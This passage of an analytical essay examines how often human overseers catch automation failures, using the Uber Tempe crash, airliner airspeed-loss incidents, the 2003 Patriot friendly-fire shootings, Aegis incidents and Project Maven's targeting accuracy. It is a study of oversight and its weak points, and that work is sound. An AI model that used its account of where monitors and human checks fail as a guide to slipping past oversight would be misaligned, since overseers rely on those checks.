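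Uber had programmed the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently for hazards that weren't there. Nothing alerted the driver when the delay began. Once it ended, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently.

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay, it would have hit her at about 18 mph (28 km/h). This rough calculation ignores the time the brakes need to build up force, so the speed after braking would have been higher than that.

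The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put her phone 34% of the time. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 uninterrupted seconds on the road where the crash later happened.

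Anyone watching the road could have recognised a woman with a bicycle, and Uber had trained its drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. The safeguard relied on the overseer noticing her in time, which did not happen. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

That may be a little optimistic about avoiding the crash. The car was on a curve until 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who first saw Herzberg as the road straightened would have needed to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. In the Swedish test-track experiments, 28% of drivers crashed when they had about three seconds to respond. But even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

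Uber relied on the driver as its main safeguard in an emergency, but several of its decisions made that safeguard weaker or left nothing behind it:

- Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking when it was driving, partly because the radars of the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
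- In autumn 2017, Uber went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).
- Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Those uneventful trips probably made looking away seem safer than it was. Frequent checks of the recordings could have countered this.

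After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away, and stopped the software from delaying emergency braking. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and changed how its software predicts where people will go. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. The braking and software changes could help even if the driver were distracted again.

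### Why accident reports can't give a rescue rate

These accidents show that human oversight can fail, and the reasons are unusually clear. But accident records can't be used to work out how often it fails, because when an overseer steps in successfully, there is usually no accident to investigate.

Suppose automated systems fail dangerously 10,000 times. If people prevent an accident in 99% of these cases, investigators have 100 accidents to study. If people prevent an accident in 10%, investigators have 9,000. Either way, the overseer failed in every accident they study, so investigators can't work out how often overseers succeed from the accidents alone. They also need to know how many dangerous failures there were.

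Statistics on human error have the same gap. In Senate testimony, the NTSB directly linked the large majority of the 36,560 deaths on US highways in 2018 to human error. That is a good reason to try to prevent these errors. But the figure leaves out every crash that a driver avoided, so it can't show whether people would be good or bad at correcting a self-driving car.

An accident record can even list a possible rescue as a crash. Uber's records show 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the one in Tempe. In one of them, the driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane. The driver hit a parked car but may well have prevented a head-on collision.

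Famous rescues such as Petrov's have the opposite bias, and collecting more cases of either kind does not produce a rate.

### Other flights that lost their airspeed

The BEA's report covers both crashes and safe outcomes after the kind of fault that affected flight 447. Its list of earlier accidents includes three crashes in which false airspeed readings confused the crew: a Northwest Airlines flight in 1974, and Birgenair and Aeroperú flights in 1996. The BEA also studied 13 flights on which an Airbus A330 or A340 temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and all 13 aircraft stayed within the limits of safe flight. The rescue rate would be zero if calculated from the three crashes alone and 100% if calculated from the 13 incidents alone.

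The 13 flights are closer to ordinary experience, but they are not a fair sample either. The BEA chose flights for which it had both crew reports and recorded data, which excluded any flight whose crew had died. The sample is also small. Even if crews lost the aircraft in 20% of such cases, there would be about a 5% chance of all 13 flights ending safely.

The crews mostly held a cruising attitude or descended, which was safe even if they didn't understand what was wrong. Four crews failed to identify the situation as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure for it. On one flight, the speed readings were continuously invalid for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than the 29 seconds on flight 447's left-hand display.

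Another crew had come closer to making flight 447's mistake in November 2003, when the autopilot of an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM disconnected after ice blocked at least two probes. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. They set off the stall warning several times, but they responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

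The TAM flight suggests that other trained pilots might also have a violent first reaction. The BEA reached a similar conclusion about the first, brief stall warnings on flight 447, because other crews had also treated such warnings as false. Unlike the crew of flight 447, the TAM pilots responded to the later stall warnings.

### Qantas flight 72

A Qantas crew faced a more direct conflict with their automation on 7 October 2008, less than eight months before flight 447. Their A330 was cruising from Singapore towards Perth when one of its three air-data units began producing short bursts of wrong values. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received false stall and overspeed warnings. About two minutes later, wrong angle-of-attack readings got through the flight-control computers' checks, and the computers pushed the nose down sharply.

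The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The crew then regained control and levelled off. After a second, smaller dive a few minutes later, they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely. The dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew, but nobody died. In their final report in 2011, Australian investigators traced the dives to a flaw in how the computers filtered the angle readings.

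The stall warning was false on the Qantas flight and genuine on flight 447. Neither "always obey the stall warning" nor "ignore it when the instruments disagree" would have been right for both crews. They had to check the warning against other evidence, such as the position of the nose, the engine power and whether the aircraft was losing height. The Qantas pilots could do this without knowing why the computers had pushed the nose down.

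It is hard to say how much worse the flight would have gone without the pilots. The faulty commands were brief, and the aircraft might have levelled off from the first dive without much help. But somebody still had to land it while its warnings and some of its controls were unreliable.

The case is well known partly because so many people were hurt. If the captain had prevented the dives, the passengers might never have heard about the fault, and public records would contain much less about it.

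### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Researchers need data from ordinary flights to find out what pilots do when nothing goes badly wrong. NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook argued in 2019 that aviation safety had concentrated too much on human error and too little on what people do to keep flights safe. They cited a 2013 report in which a working group of US regulators and industry estimated that pilots intervene to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights.

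If the estimate is right, pilots deal with a malfunction on 200,000 of every million flights, and nearly all of those flights end without an accident. This is strong evidence that accident reports give a misleading picture of how pilots usually perform. But the figure doesn't measure how often pilots prevent accidents, because a malfunction can be as minor as a failed radio with a working spare, and many have nothing to do with the automation that flies the aircraft.

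The pilots' success rate depends heavily on how many of the malfunctions were dangerous. Suppose a million flights have 200,000 malfunctions, one of which leads to a crash because the pilots fail to deal with it. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have destroyed the aircraft without their help, pilots faced 200 dangerous cases and prevented a crash in 99.5% of them. If only one in 100,000 was that serious, they faced two and prevented one crash. The crash and severity figures are invented, but both success rates are compatible with a malfunction on 20% of flights.

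### What a fair estimate would need

Researchers would have to choose cases by the type of failure, regardless of how they ended. They could, for example, include every flight on which the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings disagreed. They would need to find these flights in recorded data, because crews may not report a problem they handled easily, never noticed or would prefer to forget.

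They would then have to estimate what would have happened without the person's intervention. The BEA's simulation did this for the start of flight 447, and Volvo's did something similar for its own braking system in Tempe. Uber also collected some useful data: after a driver took over, the tablet offered a button marked "Critical" for potentially hazardous situations. But the button recorded only the driver's opinion, and the car might have braked anyway. Replaying the sensor data through the software would be a better test.

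The estimate must also count accidents that people cause. Let D be the number of failures that would cause an accident without intervention, R the number of rescues, where people prevent one of those accidents, and H the number of accidents that people cause by intervening when the situation would otherwise have ended safely. The rescue rate is R / D, but human oversight reduces the number of accidents by R − H. With 100 dangerous failures, 90 rescues and 30 harmful interventions, the rescue rate is 90%, but oversight reduces the number of accidents by only 60.

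Where flight 447 belongs in this count depends on what researchers compare the co-pilot's actions with. If the alternative is no pilot at all, the gradual roll might eventually have become dangerous, so the flight would be a failed rescue and part of D. If the alternative is a pilot who merely kept the wings level, the co-pilot's actions caused the accident, and the flight would belong in H.

To show with 95% confidence that crews lose fewer than 1% of aircraft after a particular failure, researchers would need about 300 cases without a loss. A new kind of failure may not happen 300 times, and if it did, it would no longer be new by then.

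To test the safety argument for human overseers, researchers would also have to record whether each case was unfamiliar to the system, the person or both. Herzberg's crossing was ordinary for a human driver, but Uber's software was not designed to handle it. The sudden loss of airspeed readings at cruising height was unfamiliar to flight 447's pilots as well as to its automation. People may prevent accidents in most situations like the one Uber's driver faced, if they are watching, but in far fewer like the one the pilots faced.

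A success rate measured among airline pilots would probably be too high for most other overseers. Airliners normally have two qualified pilots at the controls, and the less experienced co-pilot on flight 447 had almost 3,000 flying hours. Uber's test car had one safety driver, whose initial training had lasted about three weeks.

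## The Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. People were supervising it both times. Patriot applied rules that engineers had written about an object's speed, course and other measurements. Unlike some present-day targeting software, it did not use a trained model, so it had no training distribution. The case still resembles distribution shift because the Army used those rules in conditions they did not fit and relied on operators to notice when the rules failed.

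### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for acting on the result. In semi-automatic mode, known as "in the loop", the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, known as "on the loop", it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

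Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. Early studies suggested that Patriot's rules were too brittle for automatic use against aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told units not to use that mode.

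In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and Hawley thinks the Army became complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning that supervising an automated system is a different job from operating one. A version was published only after the Iraq shootings, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

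### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator. Scharre reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot.

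The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry's findings:

- Broad rules. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.
- No identification reply. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded signal, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which gave the crew no warning. The battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted mode because it had not loaded the codes.
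- Missing communications. The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery, and did not have the wider picture of the airspace.
- Little time to decide. The crew had about one minute. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms.

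The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying a track as hostile, so the three safeguards that failed (automatic classification, IFF and the operator) were less independent than Scharre claims. The crew therefore had almost no evidence beyond what the software had already used. Even a careful operator who rechecked the display would have found everything consistent with a missile.

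The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have saved it. But the crew had no way of knowing this, and waiting could have killed them if the track had been a real missile.

Within days, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and destroyed its radar, but nobody died. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch.

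### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before each shot. Some units kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire a missile until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. A Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it approaches its target. Since there was no ballistic missile, Hawley thinks the seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

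Standby was a weaker human check than it appeared, because with the batteries in automatic mode, the director could not prepare the launchers without also authorising them to fire. He either did not know that the batteries were in this mode or had forgotten it under pressure.

Unlike Hawley's account, in which nobody intended to fire, two others describe a decision to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, according to which an operator approved the software's recommendation without checking it independently.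 The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

If Central Command is right that the batteries reinforced each other's mistake, their agreement may have been very weak evidence of a real missile. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they were close together and followed the same aircraft. In that case, the second battery would have helped cause the error rather than confirmed the first battery's report.

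### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot's largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the Defense Science Board counted only nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days of fighting, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot batteries deployed, friendly aircraft may have come into a battery's view millions of times.

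The two shootings were rare relative to the 41,000 sorties flown, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements that American Patriots carried out. OOD detectors have the same base-rate problem. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. An operator who trusted the rules would then usually have been right, even though the rules would have been no better at recognising aircraft.

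The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If, to use invented figures, IFF failed on 1% of the 41,000 sorties and 1% of those aircraft matched the rules for an anti-radiation missile, about four friendly aircraft would have looked like missiles. Of the eleven actual engagements by American Patriots, nine were against real ballistic missiles, one was the F/A-18 shooting, and only the Tornado was engaged as an anti-radiation missile. The crew that shot the Tornado could not have known this, because the invasion was only a few days old, but their commanders could have told them how many friendly aircraft to expect and how often IFF had failed in exercises.

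Patriot worked well against the targets it was meant for. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and the incoming missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Making operators take longer to approve each shot could have put those successes at risk.

### Training, identification or design

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team investigated, and he summarises their conclusions in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, much as Bainbridge had described in industrial control rooms. Crews then relied on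 the automation too much.

Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. After the 1991 war, the Army had cut the crews' training and assigned less experienced people to the job. Its board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking, and faulted the system's developers and users for "blind faith in technology". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. This applies even in semi-automatic mode if the operator approves whatever the software recommends.

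Other inquiries put more weight on identification and communications. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many exercises. It also found that American air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive, after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, operators had also lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

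*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information. It blames the way the Army bought the software, because soldiers tested it only when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley criticises the same process, so the disagreement is about how much difference better training could have made.

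Training could not have supplied the missing codes in the Tornado case or shown the crew where friendly aircraft were. But the Ministry of Defence found that a delay would probably have been enough to prevent the shooting, which gives some support to Hawley. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have spent more of its one minute watching the track. That could have saved the Tornado even if nobody recognised it as an aircraft, although the same habit would be dangerous against a real missile.

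The Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It thought the director had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because investigators who know a track was false can easily see which signs to believe. In his view, the crews in both shootings had done what their training and commanders encouraged. He is right that the director had been taught to trust the track, but the director may still have had evidence against it. If the board was correct, a better-prepared director might have caught the error. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it planned no disciplinary action, according to The Washington Post.

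### What the Army changed

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can get permission. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came after the order.

Scharre argues that people kept these incidents from becoming mass fratricide because they could halt the system once they saw it failing. Commanders did intervene after each loss, and a fully autonomous Patriot might well have shot down more aircraft. But no operator caught either error before the missile hit. The commanders' first remedy, standby, did not prevent the second shooting and may have helped cause it. Their second prevented further mistakes by giving up most of Patriot's protection.

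The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This preserves the second look that units had wanted standby to provide. Trainees also practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the software's classification.

A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, though they still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This rule alone would not have protected either jet in 2003, because it works only if the software recognises aircraft as aircraft, and the software had classified both jets as missiles.

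In 2017, Hawley thought that training was still too short and that operators changed jobs before becoming proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. A Kuwaiti Patriot is also one suspected cause of the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*.

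### The Navy's Aegis system

Aegis, which defends US Navy ships, has modes much like Patriot's, including one that fires without human action. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army encouraged crews to trust Patriot, while the Navy gave more responsibility to people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to send aircraft to investigate.

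Under the same manual, crews who are short of time must assume that a contact without the right IFF reply is an enemy. A Navy crew that followed this rule with one minute to decide might have shot down the Tornado too.

Kahn and colleagues also describe a case in which the crew made the error rather than the system. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. *Machine Failing* discusses a possible cause in the software. By some accounts, Aegis had automatically reassigned track numbers, so sailors who thought they were following the airliner may have been reading the altitude of a Navy jet that was landing.

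The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it uses only a handful of accidents.

In December 2024, the month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The two crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been unreliable.

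Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew labelled the two jets "unknown", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the battle watch did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Navy's investigators held the captain responsible and judged his decision wrong given the information he had. As with the Tornado, though, the crew expected missiles, had an incomplete picture of the airspace and treated a missing IFF reply as meaningful. They had been given more responsibility, but this had not ensured that they knew when their equipment was broken.

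### What would have let someone catch the errors

The Patriot crew needed evidence from outside the battery, such as a live link to headquarters showing where friendly aircraft were. Closer attention to their own display would probably not have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's board thought that a crew with wider information about the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the jet as a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The link would have needed to be running before the track appeared, because a crew with one minute to act has little time to ask for help over a relayed radio connection.

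The tactical director in the F/A-18 case first needed to know what his order would do. Separate controls for preparing and firing, and a display that clearly showed "automatic", could have prevented an accidental launch even if he had believed the false track was real. To reject the track, he would have needed information from a different kind of sensor, or from a radar far enough away to avoid the same interference.

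Crews also need to be able to wait without risking their lives. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study that Brookings cites, suggests putting more of the risk on machines so that operators can hold fire until they are surer of a target. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radar, so a crew that controlled the battery from a safe distance could wait longer and lose only equipment if they were wrong. But waiting would still endanger the people Patriot was there to protect if a ballistic missile were aimed at a barracks or a town.

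## Military image recognition after conditions change

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand, but newer military software recognises targets with trained models, which can be affected by distribution shift in the strict sense. The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones and satellites collected far more footage than its analysts could watch.

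CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name "Maven" now refers to both a set of recognition models and a software platform. The models label objects in images. The platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, shows those labels on a map with other intelligence and lets users plan a strike. A strike planned on the platform can hit the wrong building even if the recognition models made no mistake.

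### Why accuracy falls in the field

Recognition models learn what a target looks like against particular backgrounds. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) describes models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, the algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

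New seasons, equipment and sensors also change the images a model receives, and opponents change their appearance with camouflage or patterns meant to fool the software.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force told Defense One about an experimental targeting program that performed poorly after a sudden change in its data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. Someone who trusted that confidence would expect about 10 mistakes in every 100 labels, but there would be about 75.

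Simpson blamed the training data. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which change reduced accuracy the most. Simpson's 25% figure referred to a test of an experimental program, though Air Force Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions".

### How old the public figures are

Most of the published numbers are old or come from people's recollections:

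| Result | Date | Original source | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% accurate, 90% confident | 2021 | Simpson, in Defense One | New sensor and viewing angle |
| Maven about 60%, human analysts 84% | 2024 | Pentagon data in a Bloomberg report | Overall |
| Maven below 30% | 2024 | The same Bloomberg report | Bad weather or poor visibility |
| Maven below 30%, at times below 10% | First models, from 2017 on | Manson's book | New terrain |
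| Less than half of targets | March 2026 | Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker | Camouflaged targets |

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, says that the analysts in the 60% comparison worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. All the Maven figures probably describe older models than those now in use. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not recognition accuracy.

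The only recent figure from combat comes from Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, which builds semi-autonomous drones for the front line. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". His figure is an estimate rather than a test result, and it concerns a different kind of system from Maven. He thinks autonomous targeting works better in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden.

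A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors are false labels and how many are missed objects. When a system misses an object, as happened with the Marines under the cardboard box, the reviewer has no label to check.

Suppose that in footage of 100 real vehicles, Maven would find 60% and an analyst would find 84%. An analyst who checks only Maven's labels can find at most 60 vehicles. If the analyst also searches the footage, and the two miss vehicles independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.16, or 6.4%, and find about 94. In bad weather, when Maven finds only 30%, checking labels alone can yield at most 30 vehicles, but an analyst who also searches could still help find about 89, provided that the weather hasn't also made vehicles harder for the analyst to see.

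However, few analysts have time to search all the footage. If nobody would otherwise have watched it, a model that finds 60 of 100 vehicles still finds 60 that the military would have missed.

### Retraining with few confirmed answers

When conditions change, engineers need images from the new setting, people to label them, and a test on held-back images. Training one algorithm may take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. When the US used Maven to monitor refugee movements early in the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its models had been trained mainly on data from Afghanistan and were of little use. The military then had satellites photograph the new environment and added those images to the training data, as ARI, an American advocacy group, reports from an interview with Manson.

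Satellite images of Ukrainian terrain are much easier to get than images of a rare enemy missile from the right angle, so developers increasingly generate synthetic missile images from real data. These can fill in missing angles, but they may leave out features of the missile, or ways the enemy would hide it, that the developers did not know about.

Engineers also have to notice that accuracy has fallen. Statistical drift tests can show that new images differ from old ones without correct labels for the new images, but measuring accuracy requires those labels. CSIS's account of Maven describes analysts who validate individual labels, but mentions no routine measurement of accuracy during use. The analysts' decisions could substitute for correct labels, but analysts may have accepted labels that were wrong.

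Suppose a model draws 100 boxes, of which 40 are wrong, and analysts reject 25 of the wrong ones and accept everything else. The log shows 75 accepted boxes, so the model appears to be 75% accurate when it is 60% accurate. If engineers then retrain the model on the accepted boxes, 15 of those 75 training examples, or 20%, will be wrong. Objects that both the model and the analysts missed don't appear in the log.

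A strike can provide better evidence only if someone investigates it. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed five terrorists and no civilians. According to The Intercept (2019), the command admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the dead. Any engineer who had relied on the first announcement would have recorded the outcome incorrectly.

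The number of confirmed outcomes also limits what engineers can detect. If a model is normally right 60% of the time, its score on 20 confirmed cases will typically vary by about 11 percentage points by chance, so a real fall to 45% could easily go unnoticed. With 200 cases, the variation is about 3.5 points and the same fall would be obvious. But conditions may change again before the military has confirmed 200 cases. The military also mostly investigates places it has attacked, which are not a fair sample of the images the model processed.

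### What the analyst sees

An analyst using the Maven Smart System sees live video or a map, with a yellow box marking each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. The analyst can confirm or correct a label, compare aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. In 2024 the platform combined 179 data sources for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

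The most obvious way to check the software's label is to look at the underlying video, where a person can often see that a supposed launcher is a lorry. Other checks suit particular kinds of error. Radar may reveal the shape of an object under cloud, intercepted signals may show whether soldiers use a building, and older images may show that a site has changed. A second analyst who hasn't seen the label could give a more independent judgment than one who has.

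Several sources on one map may not be independent checks, because some may repeat the same old record. The map can outline a school in blue only if someone has entered the school in its data. Analysts also need to know roughly what to expect. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey argues that operators can second-guess AI when its uses are narrow, because they still have a "fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. New terrain can make both that intuition and the model less reliable.

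Even when an AI system labels an object correctly, the overseer may not know enough to decide whether to attack it. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off another's arm. The survivor, Barakat, said the men were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review, according to Shabibi (2026) in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

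Maven apparently identified the vehicle correctly. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was judging its passengers to be a threat, which would not have counted as an error in a test of the model's vehicle recognition. But without the detection, people might never have had to make that judgment.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting argue that its precision will reduce civilian and friendly-fire casualties, as an excerpt from Manson's book in Breaking Defense (2026) describes. Shabibi tested this against the records of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and he compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

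| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths come from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a difference of that size would arise fairly often by chance.

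Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Around the same time, the military also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

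The military also keeps secret which strikes used Maven. The 153 strikes may include many in which the software played no part, so even a large effect could disappear in the average. Shabibi acknowledges these limits and concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased civilian deaths, and they don't rule out that deaths would have risen further without it.

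Somalia is also a doubtful example of distribution shift. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, although ARI names Afghanistan as the main source of early data. If Shabibi is right, the models had at least been trained on footage of that landscape.

To estimate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes under the same rules. They would also need reliable counts of the dead. The Intercept (2020) reports that until early 2020 Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids had killed only two civilians, a total that Airwars disputed. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 but stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025.

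### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to at least 175, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up separating the school from the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school got its own entrances and a painted sports field.

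The Pentagon has not released its findings, although Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported demands for them in July. What is public comes mostly from officials who spoke to journalists:

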